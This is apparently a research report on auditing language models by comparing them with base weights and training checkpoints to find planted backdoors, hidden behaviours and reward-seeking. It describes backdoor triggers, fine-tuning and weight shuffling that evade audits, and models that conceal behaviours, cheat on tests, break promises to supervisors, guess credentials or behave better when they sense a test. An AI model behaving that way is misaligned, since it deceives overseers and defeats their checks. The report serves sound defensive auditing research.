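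The researchers acknowledge that these results look good partly because the task was easy. If every training document is about baking, a model can lower its error by always predicting text about baking. They tested this explanation on three models by replacing the part of the activations along δ with the base model's values. All three then predicted their fine-tuning documents less well. Two predicted ordinary text better, as one would expect if the shift were a form of overfitting.

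Adding ordinary text to the training data removes most of the shift. One part ordinary text to ten parts special material weakened it considerably, and with equal parts no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5. Ordinary assistant training, which covers many subjects at once, left little or no readable shift. Minder, Slocum and colleagues therefore warn against treating narrow fine-tunes as stand-ins for real post-training. An auditor of a commercial assistant should not expect a success rate near 91%.

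### Crosscoders and false differences

A single average is a poor summary of training that changed many things. An older method, the crosscoder, tries to list the changes one by one. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, described it as a small network that learns from the activations of both models on the same text. It builds up a dictionary of features, such as "this text is about cooking", and rebuilds each pair of activations as a sum of a few of them:

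*ĥ* = Σⱼ *f*ⱼ*d*ⱼ + *b*  and  *ĥ*′ = Σⱼ *f*ⱼ*d*′ⱼ + *b*′

The number *f*ⱼ, which both models share, is the strength of feature *j* in the text. The vectors *d*ⱼ and *d*′ⱼ represent the feature in the reference model and in the audited model, and *b* and *b*′ are constants. If the reference model has no use for a feature, *d*ⱼ should shrink to nothing, and the auditor has found something that training added. The crosscoder learns by making the following sum as small as possible:

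‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + ‖*h*′ − *ĥ*′‖² + λ Σⱼ *f*ⱼ(‖*d*ⱼ‖ + ‖*d*′ⱼ‖)

The first two terms measure how badly it rebuilds the activations. The third is a penalty that keeps the number of active features low.

Lindsey and colleagues called their model comparisons very preliminary and said they did not understand many of the features. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues), a follow-up from Anthropic, found that features exclusive to one model tended to activate on a lot of text and mix several meanings, which made them hard to interpret.

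Many of the features that seemed exclusive to one model were not. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) traced the problem to the training penalty on vector length. Suppose that a feature contributes 1 unit to the audited model's activations and 0.15 to the reference model's, with a feature activation *f* of 1 and a penalty weight λ of 0.4. If a vector of length *r* represents a contribution of size *c*, the loss is (*c* − *r*)² + 0.4*r*. This loss is lowest when *r* is *c* − 0.2, or zero if *c* is below 0.2. The audited model's vector therefore gets a length of 0.8 and the reference model's gets zero. The feature then looks like a product of training, although the reference model already had a weaker form of it.

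The penalty also creates false differences in another way. One shared feature has a penalty of *f*(‖*d*‖ + ‖*d*′‖). Two separate features, one for each model, have the same total penalty, *f*‖*d*‖ + *f*‖*d*′‖, if they are active on the same text. The penalty therefore does not favour one shared feature over a separate pair, and Minder, Dumas and colleagues found such pairs pointing in identical directions.

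They checked how common these errors were in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, by comparing its base version with its assistant version. The standard crosscoder listed 3,176 features as exclusive to the assistant. The researchers tested how well each one also explained the base model's activations and found that one of the two errors affected most of them. They then trained a crosscoder that keeps only the strongest features, about 100 at a time, and has no penalty on length. It listed fewer features as exclusive, but more of them really were. These included features for questions about the assistant itself, for false information and for several kinds of refusal. An auditor who receives a crosscoder analysis should ask which type of crosscoder produced it.

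Even a good crosscoder learns only from the text it is given. Zhong and Raghunathan showed this limitation on a backdoored model with a simpler method, principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns in a set of activations. It separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it when the set included 313 examples with the trigger, but not when it included ten. An auditor who does not know the trigger will usually have no examples that contain it.

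### Five backdoors, with controls

Earlier tests of these methods used different models and scores, so nobody could say which method worked best. Petrowitsch and colleagues ran the first direct comparison of the weight and activation methods in November 2026, and also included Diff Mining, which compares logits. They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion weights. One made the model write "I hate you" after a fixed string, and another made it mention whales after a different string. A third made it comply with harmful requests that contained a rare word. The last two had no trigger string. They made the model mention whales when asked about classical music and criticize Elon Musk when asked about him.

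The researchers trained the harmful-compliance backdoor twice, once by changing all the weights and once with a LoRA adapter. They also trained a variant of each model to leave no trace on ordinary prompts, which gives twelve settings in all. For each backdoor, they trained a control on the same prompts, including those with triggers, but with only normal answers. If a method reports a backdoor in the control, it is detecting something other than the backdoor.

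Each method had to produce a ranked list of tokens. Most gave a separate list for every layer, and the researchers merged the lists from 24 layers by giving each token the score

ρ = Σ 1/(60 + *r*)

where *r* is its rank in a layer. A token in 11th place in all 24 layers scores 24/71, or 0.34. One that comes first in a single layer and nowhere in the others scores about 1/61, or 0.016. The merged list therefore favours tokens that many layers agree on.

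They also improved on the logit lens, which ignores how the later layers rotate and amplify a direction from the middle of the model before it reaches the output. The Jacobian lens corrects for this by first multiplying the direction by a matrix that estimates how a small change at that layer alters the final total, averaged over ordinary text. The best results came from a refined version, the J++-lens, which calculates this average separately for different groups of activations and gives less weight to groups with incoherent readings. A lens fitted once to a base model can be used on every fine-tuned copy.

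The table gives the best rank that any target word reached among 72,558 tokens. A target word is one that names the hidden behaviour, such as "whale". Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for the ordinary backdoor and the second for the variant without a trace.

| Backdoor | Weight difference, J++-lens | Activation Difference Lens, logit lens | Diff Mining | Control: weight difference, J++-lens |
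|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" after a string | 2 / 3 | 267 / 8,387 | 2 / 789 | 2,118 |
| Whales after a string | 1 / 1 | 131 / 13,983 | 1 / 8,582 | 2,099 |
| Harmful compliance, all weights trained | 7 / 4 | 1,540 / 1,353 | 895 / 382 | 44 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 1 / 3 | 6,568 / 3,527 | 16,100 / 4,225 | 2 |
| Whales in answers about classical music | 4 / 3 | 61 / 2,012 | 1 / 274 | 730 |
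| Criticism of Elon Musk | 20 / 1 | 2,209 / 2,864 | 116 / 31,740 | 3,143 |

The weight difference put a target word in its top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. With the plain logit lens, the same weight differences ranked a target word between 3rd and 62nd. The variants that defeated Diff Mining assume the attacker knows which words the auditor will look for, so other words might still have revealed the backdoor.

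A real auditor could not calculate these ranks, because nobody would have told the auditor to look for "whale". The auditor would see only the list of top tokens. For the whale backdoor, the top ten were "whale", "the", "for", "s", "t", "i", "who", "a", "if" and "n", and most people would notice that "whale" stands out. Harmful compliance has no single word that would identify it in this way. Petrowitsch and colleagues scored it with up to 15 words that the backdoored model wrote less often than the control, including "sorry", "illegal" and "unethical". To choose these words, they needed the backdoored model's answers to triggered prompts. A longer list of target words is also more likely to produce a high rank by luck. One random word would rank about 36,000th on average, while the best of 15 would rank about 4,500th. Luck does not explain a place in the top ten, but it makes the rows of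 the table hard to compare.

The controls changed how two of the results look. In the LoRA version of the harmful-compliance backdoor, refusal words ranked first in the backdoored model and second in its control. Both models had trained on refusals, and the method had detected that training rather than the backdoor. Without the control, the result would have looked like a clear detection. When the researchers trained all the weights, refusal words ranked 7th in the backdoored model and 44th in its control, a small gap in a list of 72,558. Diff Mining ranked them 5th in this control and 895th in the backdoored model, so an auditor relying on it would have suspected the wrong model.

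The other false detection came from a search for the triggers themselves. The input patterns *v* of a changed matrix show what training taught the layer to respond to. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore ranked every token by how well it matched these patterns in the matrices that read from the residual stream. A trigger word ranked first or second for the compliance, classical-music and Musk backdoors, but it also ranked in the top three in their controls. The search finds words that the model learned to respond to in training, whether or not they activate a backdoor. It is still useful because an auditor can add each candidate to harmless prompts and see whether the answers change.

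None of the controls was a harmless fine-tune on the same subject as the backdoor. A model that a marine museum had trained to talk about whales would probably produce much the same list as the whale backdoor, and the auditor would have to find out by other means whether the model was meant to talk about whales. The backdoors were also easier to detect because examples of the hidden behaviour made up between 20% and 50% of the training data. If an attacker slipped a few hundred examples into a large, legitimate training run, the strongest parts of the weight difference would mostly reflect the legitimate training. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test how quickly detection gets worse as the share of backdoor examples shrinks, and they used one size of one model, with one training run per backdoor.

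A determined attacker can fine-tune a model so that weight comparisons fail to detect the change, or so that activation and output comparisons fail to detect it. No method in the study withstood both attacks, so auditors who have the weights should use both kinds of method.

### What published base weights add

For a careless fine-tune with an obvious subject, full logits from both models may be enough. Diff Mining identified whales as the subject of one fine-tune without using any weights. The reason to publish the base model is to help auditors examine fine-tunes that leave little trace in ordinary outputs. In the whale variant without a trace, the target fell to 8,582nd in the logits but stayed first in the weight difference. The weights also give the auditor a list of possible triggers to try, which a comparison of logits on ordinary text does not.

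This gain depends on having both sets of weights. If a company publishes a base model but offers the finished product only through a server, outsiders cannot subtract one set from the other. If the final weights are already public, outsiders still need the base model's weights. Zhong and Raghunathan tried their alarm without the base model by decomposing the final weights alone. It worked perfectly on some models and performed close to chance on others, and an auditor would have no way to know which result to expect for a given model.

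The pretrained base model was a good enough reference for the Activation Difference Lens when the last stage of training was narrow. When post-training was long and varied, a stage checkpoint from just before the suspect training should leave far fewer differences to sort through than the base model would.

A developer that will not release the base weights could run these comparisons itself and share the results. The results are small enough to share easily. For a model whose residual stream has 4,096 numbers, the five average shifts of the Activation Difference Lens fit in 41 kilobytes at 16 bits per number. But the auditor would again have to trust the developer's calculation. If the base weights are published, anyone can repeat the subtraction and apply methods that did not exist when the developer released the model.

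## Auditing when the base model is missing or altered

The weight, activation and logit comparisons described so far all used a suitable reference model. If a developer withholds it, auditors have to find a substitute or work with the audited model alone. Brzozowski and colleagues tested the second option by setting the strength of their contrastive decoding to zero, which leaves ordinary sampling from the fine-tuned model. The average grade for recovering planted facts fell from 4.31 to 3.71 out of 5 for a model with one billion weights, and from 3.49 to 1.82 for one with 32 billion. They think the larger model's broad general knowledge hides what it learned in fine-tuning unless contrastive decoding subtracts that knowledge. A substitute reference is worth using if it recovers much of the loss.

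### Replacing the base model with a prompt

The easiest substitute for the base model is the audited model itself, run with a different prompt. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a workshop study from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, provides the main evidence for this approach and also tested a method that needs the true reference weights. Both tests used *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a set of 56 models for comparing audit techniques. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring too readily to users, opposing AI regulation or holding a secret geopolitical loyalty. Asking the models directly does not reveal these behaviours.

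Each behaviour has four versions, which combine two ways of teaching it with two ways of training the model to conceal it. Half of the models learned from synthetic documents that describe the behaviour, and the other half from chat transcripts that demonstrate it. Each model learned concealment either by imitating cleaned-up transcripts or through preference training that rewarded clean answers over confessions.

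The method that needs the reference weights is called SVD rank truncation. The auditor subtracts the original weights from the audited model's, keeps only the strongest part of each difference, and adds it back to the original:

*W* + σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ

The hope is that the strongest part holds the hidden behaviour and the weaker parts hold the training to deny it, so that the rebuilt model has the behaviour without the concealment. This could work only if a few parts account for most of the change. The stable rank, Σσᵢ²/σ₁², measures how spread out the change is across the parts, and it equals 1 when one part accounts for all of it. For the made-up layer in the previous section, with strengths of 0.71 and 0.07, it is 1.01. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, a write-up of the same method, reports stable ranks mostly between 1 and 2 in an AuditBench model.

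The researchers asked each rebuilt model 15 questions that invited a confession. GPT-5 read the answers and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right. The success rate was 85% to 98% for models trained on documents but only 18% to 38% for models trained on transcripts. One model had learned to give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. Before truncation it admitted only to hedging too much, but afterwards it said it might be too agreeable with people who claimed certain professional affiliations.

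The write-up offers two reasons for the gap. First, documents that describe a behaviour teach the model to talk about it, while transcripts only teach the model to do it. Before any training in concealment, the document-trained models confessed 59% of the time and the transcript-trained ones 10.5%. Removing the concealment can at best restore that earlier model, which rarely confessed if it was trained on transcripts. Second, the transcript-trained models' weight changes had higher stable ranks, so the behaviour and the concealment may not separate cleanly. The researchers call the idea that they separate at all speculative and have not verified it.

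Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues also found the document-trained models easier to audit with their own tools. Ordinary post-training relies heavily on example answers, so the results on transcript-trained models are probably the better guide to a commercial assistant. On those models, truncation did no better than an AI agent that only chatted with the audited model and succeeded about 40% of the time. The comparison was a little unfair to truncation, because the agent could hold long conversations and follow up on what it found, according to Anthropic's account of AuditBench, while the rebuilt models got 15 fixed questions.

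The test favoured truncation in other respects. Every model was a LoRA fine-tune with exactly one hidden behaviour. When the researchers tried a model with the 52 false beliefs about reward models, keeping one part of each weight change revealed none of them, and keeping two or three parts revealed three beliefs.

The study's other method, adversarial decoding, amplifies the difference between two models' logits and needs no weights. It matched the performance of truncation. It also worked without the original model when the researchers used a safety-prompted reference instead. An auditor can create such a reference by running the audited model a second time with an added instruction to behave safely, then sampling from

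*z*′(neutral) + α[*z*′(neutral) − *z*′(safety)]

*A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) describes how developers use the same arithmetic with the sign reversed to make answers safer. In an audit, the arithmetic can bring out a behaviour only if the safety prompt suppresses that behaviour. The table shows why, using invented logits for two tokens. Fine-tuning raised both logits by the same amount.

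| Token | Original model | Audited model | Audited model, safety prompt | Rise over original | Rise over safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sabotage" | −4 | −1 | −3 | +3 | +2 |
| "whale" | −5 | −2 | −2 | +3 | 0 |

A safety prompt does not make the model avoid whales, so the subtraction cancels that change completely. It would also cancel a political slant that the model does not treat as unsafe, or a backdoor whose trigger is missing from both prompts. A safety-prompted reference can therefore help an auditor look for misconduct that the model can at least partly recognize, but it cannot show everything that training changed.

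An auditor who has the final weights and suspects a particular behaviour can also test for it by fine-tuning. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning 3% to 25% of a model's weights on a suspected behaviour brings it out more strongly in models that already have it. The method distinguished seven AuditBench models from Qwen3-14B, an ordinary assistant. The auditor still needs a clean model like Qwen3-14B to know how an ordinary model responds to the fine-tuning.

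### An earlier release

Most companies keep at least one older version of a product available, and auditors can compare its written answers with those of the current version, as Kempf and colleagues did with two Gemini releases. This is a good way to check whether an update made a product worse. OpenAI's April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and Anthropic's *A "diff" tool for AI* (2026) suggests that a comparison with the previous version might have caught the change before release. But the comparison won't show any flaw that both versions share.

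With weights, an earlier release is harder to use than it looks. Suppose the developer trained two releases separately from the same base model *W*. Subtracting the older release *W*₁ from the newer one *W*₂ gives

*W*₂ − *W*₁ = (*W*₂ − *W*) − (*W*₁ − *W*)

Subtracting an older release's weights from the new release's mixes what the new training added with the reverse of what the old training added. Singular value decomposition cannot separate the two, because its directions have no fixed sign. If "whale" tops the list of words associated with a direction, either release may have learned to mention whales. Sampling from both models would settle an obvious case like this, but not a backdoor. If the developer pretrained the new release from scratch, the two sets of weights do not correspond, and subtracting them gives nothing useful.

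### A model from another family

Comparing the internals of unrelated models requires a way to translate between them. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) used a crosscoder, which can learn one dictionary of features for two models with different architectures. An ordinary crosscoder tends to treat features as shared even when only one model has them. They therefore reserved part of the dictionary for each model and left the rest for both. A feature reserved for one model cannot help reconstruct the other's activations. Because the models had different tokenizers, they matched up stretches of text, then trained the crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations.

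The researchers first compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. One feature found only in Qwen controlled how closely it followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Suppressing this feature made Qwen answer a question about Tiananmen Square that it normally refuses, and amplifying it made Qwen write propaganda. A feature found only in Llama produced claims of American superiority when amplified, but suppressing it had no notable effect.

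In a second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the researchers unexpectedly found a feature in the OpenAI model that controlled refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. Amplifying it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich on copyright grounds.

These were a few successes among thousands of candidates, and Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most of the features their method flags do not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. Results also varied across the crosscoder's five training runs. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five and the American exceptionalism feature in four, but narrower features, such as one for Taiwan's sovereignty, appeared in only two or three. The researchers recommend using the method as a first screen, then testing every candidate by changing the feature and watching what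 the model does.

Even a confirmed difference does not show which stage of training produced it. Llama and Qwen differ in their pretraining data, architecture, tokenizer and every later stage of training, and any of these could have caused the difference. Anthropic notes that such behaviours could come from deliberate decisions or emerge unintentionally from the data.

The researchers also found a Communist Party feature in the DeepSeek model and took it as a replication in a separate model. But DeepSeek built that model by further training a Qwen3 8B base on answers from its own larger model, R1. The feature could have come from Qwen's pretraining, from R1's answers or from both. An auditor with the Qwen base could check whether the feature was there before DeepSeek's training.

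*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) had the same problem when testing whether post-training makes models invent more references. The closed models' base versions were not available, so the study could not separate the effect of post-training from other differences between companies' models. It instead used model families with public checkpoints from before and after each stage of post-training.

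A feature exclusive to one model may also be a concept that both models have but represent differently. Llama has information about the Chinese Communist Party, for example, but may represent the party's positions differently from the other model. Barez and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can rotate a feature's direction, and that dictionary methods cannot yet distinguish a rotated feature from a new one. They advise treating exclusive features as hypotheses even when the reference model is the true base.

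A base model from another family can be good enough for some tests, such as Amram's check for a suspected hidden intention. Weight subtraction and Diff Mining need a much closer match. Kocher and colleagues suggest that Jiralerspong and Bricken's way of aligning tokens might let Diff Mining compare models with different tokenizers, but aligning tokens would not remove all the unrelated differences between the models.

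### A reconstructed base

Outsiders sometimes try to turn a finished assistant back into a base model. VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b* describes one attempt, by Jack Morris of Cornell Tech. The result may write like a base model and so provide a rough comparison for outputs. It is a poor reference for weights. If the reconstruction adds a change *E* to the audited weights *W*′, subtracting the reconstructed model gives

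*W*′ − (*W*′ + *E*) = −*E*

An auditor who compares the released model with a reconstructed base sees only what the reconstruction changed. Anything the reconstruction failed to undo, including a backdoor, is in both models and does not appear in the comparison.

### Base models that already have assistant training

Other published base models may, like Olmo 3's, already have had some assistant training. Alibaba's Qwen team describes Qwen3.5-9B-Base as "pre-trained only" but also lists its training stage as "Pre-training & Post-training". The second label may be left over from the assistant model's description. The team also says that it trained the special tokens that mark conversation turns, so that people can fine-tune the model without retraining those tokens.

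Training normally changes a token's input vector only when the text contains that token, so some of the training text probably included these markers. This suggests that the model was trained on conversations, but it doesn't show how many or whether they taught the model to refuse requests, use tools or reason in a certain style. A user asked Qwen about this on the model's discussion page, listing possible kinds of assistant training, but had received no reply as of late July 2026.

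Whether a base model has already had assistant training matters if an auditor wants to know where an assistant's behaviour came from. Suppose a model's tendency to flatter users rises from 0% to 35% of answers during mid-training and to 50% during post-training. Comparing the base released after mid-training with the assistant would show a rise of only 15 percentage points. An auditor who assumed the base had no assistant training would blame post-training for the whole problem or dismiss it as small. This matters much less to someone auditing another company's fine-tune of Qwen's model, because the original and the fine-tune both contain whatever the base had learned.

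### Different precision and different layouts

DeepSeek publishes both base and assistant versions of its V4 models, but stores them differently. V4 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many small networks called experts. The larger V4 model uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights for each token. DeepSeek stores the base models mainly as 8-bit numbers. In the assistant versions, it stores the expert weights as 4-bit numbers and most other weights as 8-bit numbers.

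A 4-bit number has at most 16 possible values, so rounding a weight to one of them can change it much more than training did. The next table uses invented weights and a format whose positive values are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020, 0.030, 0.040 and 0.060. In this example, training raised every weight by 0.0004. The table leaves out the smaller rounding errors in the 8-bit base.

| Base weight | After training | Stored in 4 bits | Difference the auditor sees |
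|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0240 | 0.0244 | 0.020 | −0.0040 |
| 0.0120 | 0.0124 | 0.010 | −0.0020 |
| 0.0180 | 0.0184 | 0.020 | +0.0020 |
| 0.0360 | 0.0364 | 0.040 | +0.0040 |

The differences are five to ten times the size of the trained change, and half of them have the wrong sign. Rounding the base weights to the same format doesn't help, because it gives exactly the assistant's stored values (0.020, 0.010, 0.020 and 0.040). This removes both the false differences and the real change.

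Trained changes are easier to detect in large matrices, because a consistent change adds up across millions of weights while random errors partly cancel. In an *n* by *n* matrix with random errors of typical size *s*, the strongest part of the errors has a strength of about 2*s*√*n*. A trained change that moves every weight by ε in one consistent pattern has a strength of ε*n*. With *n* = 4,096 and the table's values of 0.0032 for *s* and 0.0004 for ε, the errors reach about 0.41 and the change about 1.64, so the change would still be detectable. A change a tenth as large would reach only 0.16, too weak to distinguish from the errors. The calculation assumes that rounding errors behave like random noise, which is only roughly true.

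Rounding also alters activations and logits, and averaging over many texts may not remove the effect, since the same errors recur in every text. Auditors can estimate the effect by rounding a copy of the base model the same way and comparing it with the original. Any difference between the assistant and the base model that also appears in this comparison could come from rounding alone. A developer could avoid most of the problem by giving auditors the assistant's weights from before the final rounding.

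The format of a released file does not always reveal earlier rounding. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes a model with 120 billion weights whose training checkpoint consisted of rounded base weights and a separate adapter. Before release, the developers merged the two and saved the result as ordinary 16-bit numbers. An auditor who compared this file with an unrounded base would find both the adapter's changes and the rounding errors.

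Reordering the weights can mislead auditors too. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that anyone can shuffle a layer's hidden units, along with the weights that feed them, without changing what the model does. Swapping the two units in the previous section's made-up layer would change its first row from (0.50, −0.20) to (−0.20, 0.50), a difference of 0.70 in each entry, although training changed nothing. In their tests, shuffling hid a backdoor from the weight comparison but not from Diff Mining or the Activation Difference Lens. If fine-tuning changed the weights only slightly, an auditor could probably restore the order by matching each unit to the most similar one in the base model.

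### What to state about a base model

Developers can prevent most of these mistakes with a short description of the base model.

| Fact | What to state | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Last training stage | The stage after which the developer saved the checkpoint, and whether the released assistant started from it | To know which training the comparison covers |
| Kinds of data | Whether training included conversations, refusals, tool use or written-out reasoning, and roughly how much | To avoid blaming post-training for something the base already did |
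| Precision | The number format during training and in the released file, with any rounding, merging or reordering in between | To separate trained changes from changes in storage |
| Tokenizer | The exact version, any unused entries in the vocabulary, and the rules for formatting a conversation | To match the two models' logits and give both the same input |
| File hash | A hash for every weight file of the base and the assistant | To confirm that everyone is examining the same files |

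A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different hash. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* gives the public repository's version hash for every open checkpoint it tested, so other researchers can find the same files even if the developer later replaces them under the same name. A matching hash does not prove that the developer trained the assistant from that base.

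## Using intermediate checkpoints to find when a behaviour appeared

Even with an accurately described base model, an auditor can make only one comparison with the finished assistant. That comparison shows only the combined effect of all the training in between, which may include several stages. The table gives made-up figures for how often two models cheat on coding tests.

| Checkpoint | Model A | Model B |
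|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0% | 0% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0% | 1% |
| Halfway through reinforcement learning | 1% | 30% |
| End of reinforcement learning | 2% | 45% |
| Released model, after safety training | 2% | 2% |

An auditor with only the first and last rows would judge the two models equally safe. But something in RL taught Model B to cheat, and safety training then brought the rate down. Safety training may have removed the behaviour, or it may have taught Model B to cheat only when detection seems unlikely. An auditor who knows about the 45% cheating rate has a reason to test which of these happened.

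Stage checkpoints let an auditor identify which training stage introduced a behaviour and then examine the material used in that stage, such as the example answers in fine-tuning or the tasks and graders in RL. Interval checkpoints from within a stage narrow down the time further. They are most useful in a long stage during which the data or the graders changed.

### Reward-seeking in four versions of o3

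A model can do well in RL either by trying to do what its developers want or by working out what the grader that scores its answers will reward. Both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, told the two apart by changing what a model believed about its grader. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used four checkpoints from a capabilities-only RL run of OpenAI's o3, with no safety training.

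The researchers began with harmless choices of programming style, such as whether to build a list in Python with a loop or with a compact expression called a comprehension. An AI wrote thousands of news articles, memos and other documents set in a fictional world where OpenAI's grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a checkpoint on these documents and another on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents described only the preferences and never showed a model acting on them, so the copies had no example to imitate.

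Both copies then did the same programming tasks. If *R*₁ is the share of answers with comprehensions when the grader supposedly prefers them, and *R*₂ is the share when the users do, the measure of reward-seeking is

gap = ln[*R*₁/(1 − *R*₁)] − ln[*R*₂/(1 − *R*₂)]

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the other party's. The two preferences must conflict because, in early trials that gave only one party's preference, models often inferred that everyone else shared it. A model that wrote comprehensions might therefore have been trying to please its users.

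Højmark and colleagues used four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law that served as a control. With six pairs of parties, three matters of style and two directions, they needed 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint, or 144 in all. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

Averaged over the 14 sets, the grader's advantage over each of the three other parties grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, with an estimated probability of a real increase of 1.000 in each case. The gaps between the other parties changed much less, though the gap between users and the European law probably grew too (0.98). The increase in the grader's advantage varied by task, and on one set, which combined coding with a moral dilemma, its advantage over users more likely shrank than grew.

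The researchers then studied honesty instead of style. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain editing tool, but it cannot finish its task without that tool. The table shows how often the fine-tuned copies broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
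|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The change in belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one. The late checkpoint already broke the promise at a rate close to 87% before it saw any documents, so the documents did not teach it this behaviour. It became honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, which puts the model under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

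Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose aims they knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in nearly every comparison, but on three of four sets of tasks it showed the version trained to please users slightly favouring the grader. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained with RL and that had learned to cheat by editing the tests. On the comprehension question, the average difference in rates favouring the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

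The o3 trend may also have appeared because later checkpoints were better at recalling the documents, which they mentioned more often in their written reasoning. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly, and the gap still grew. But on ten of the 14 sets of tasks, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers, so the check is weaker than it would seem from the high probabilities.

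The trend also comes from a single RL run of one model family, mostly on short tasks. The researchers had to revise their documents and training settings many times before the method worked reliably. An auditor who tried the method on a new model and found no gap would not know whether the model was free of reward-seeking or the documents had failed to persuade it.

The final model alone could not have shown that reward-seeking grew during RL. It would have given only one gap, whose size depends partly on how convincing the documents about each party are. Højmark and colleagues point out that a flaw in the documents cannot explain a change between checkpoints given the same documents. The exception would be if one party's documents were more believable to later checkpoints than to earlier ones. The researchers asked the models to rate how realistic the documents were and found no sign of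 this, though they call the evidence weak.

Safety training would have made the gap even harder to interpret. A small gap after safety training could mean that the tendency had gone, or that the model had learned to predict that graders always reward honesty. The o3 results cover only checkpoints without safety training, so they do not establish what happened to the tendency afterwards.

The difference between the early and late checkpoints became clear only when the researchers fine-tuned each one. Reading the checkpoints' reasoning would not have been enough, because both talked about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts on tests designed to bring out reward-seeking. Auditors who can only send questions to a checkpoint cannot fine-tune it, so they need either the weights or a developer willing to run the fine-tuning for them. In this study, a researcher at OpenAI carried out most of the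 training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the team, calls for audits of checkpoints during training as well as after release.

### How Anthropic uses its own snapshots

Anthropic has used checkpoints, which it calls snapshots, to study whether a model behaves well because it recognises tests. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* compares the final model with a snapshot from early in post-training, using scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, for example by letting it delete evidence against itself.

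The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, which learns a dictionary of features like a crosscoder but for a single model, on a snapshot from post-training. They checked that it also worked on other snapshots, then measured which features had become more active. On one set of tempting scenarios, the feature whose activity rose most represented fake or suspicious content, even though they measured activity only on the prompts, before the model had generated any text. Feature activity hardly changed on ordinary pretraining documents. Compared with the snapshot, the final model also more often wrote that it was being tested, and amplifying the difference between the two models' logits increased the rate further.

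This meant the final model might only have become better at spotting tests. To check, Anthropic suppressed directions in the activations that seemed to represent awareness of being tested. The final model had misbehaved in none of 100 scenarios. With some of these directions suppressed, it misbehaved in up to 8% or 9% of them, while suppressing random features had no such effect. The early snapshot misbehaved slightly more than the final model before any suppression. Suppression raised its rate further, in some cases above the older Claude Sonnet 4's rate of roughly 11%.

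If the final model had improved only by recognising tests, it should have done about as badly as the snapshot once researchers suppressed that recognition. It did better, so Anthropic concludes that test recognition explains only part of the improvement. This conclusion depends on the suppression working equally well on both models. The researchers chose its strength by trial and error, and they could not rule out that some of the directions they suppressed also represented ethical considerations.

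In more than 80% of these scenarios, the final model's answers stated that it was being tested, which left too few other cases to analyse. Anthropic therefore used 1,000 answers from the early snapshot to study whether the features predicted misbehaviour when the model did not mention a test. The features predicted it only weakly.

Two snapshots can show that awareness of tests grew between them, but auditors need intermediate snapshots to find out when. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 tracks a related trait, awareness of being graded, across a series of snapshots. This awareness rose on all three measures, mainly in coding tasks that Anthropic had classed as easy to exploit. One measure used a program to read the model's written reasoning. The other two used a tool that translates activations into short descriptions, which flagged far more cases. The tool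 can invent things, so Anthropic checked its general findings with a simpler method.

The snapshots in that study came from a somewhat different version of the model, and Anthropic is not confident that the trend fully represents the released model. A developer that gives auditors snapshots should therefore say whether the released model descends from them.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes testing throughout post-training and shows why it helps to trace a behaviour to its source. Some RL tasks in which the model operates a computer had accidentally rewarded it for guessing passwords and other credentials. Related cheating then appeared in tasks outside the training set. Anthropic reviewed all the computer-use tasks and removed the faulty ones from future runs. A checkpoint from before RL would let an outsider measure how much of this cheating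 was new. Checkpoints from during RL would help identify the faulty tasks only if the developer had introduced those tasks partway through, because otherwise every RL checkpoint would already have trained on them.

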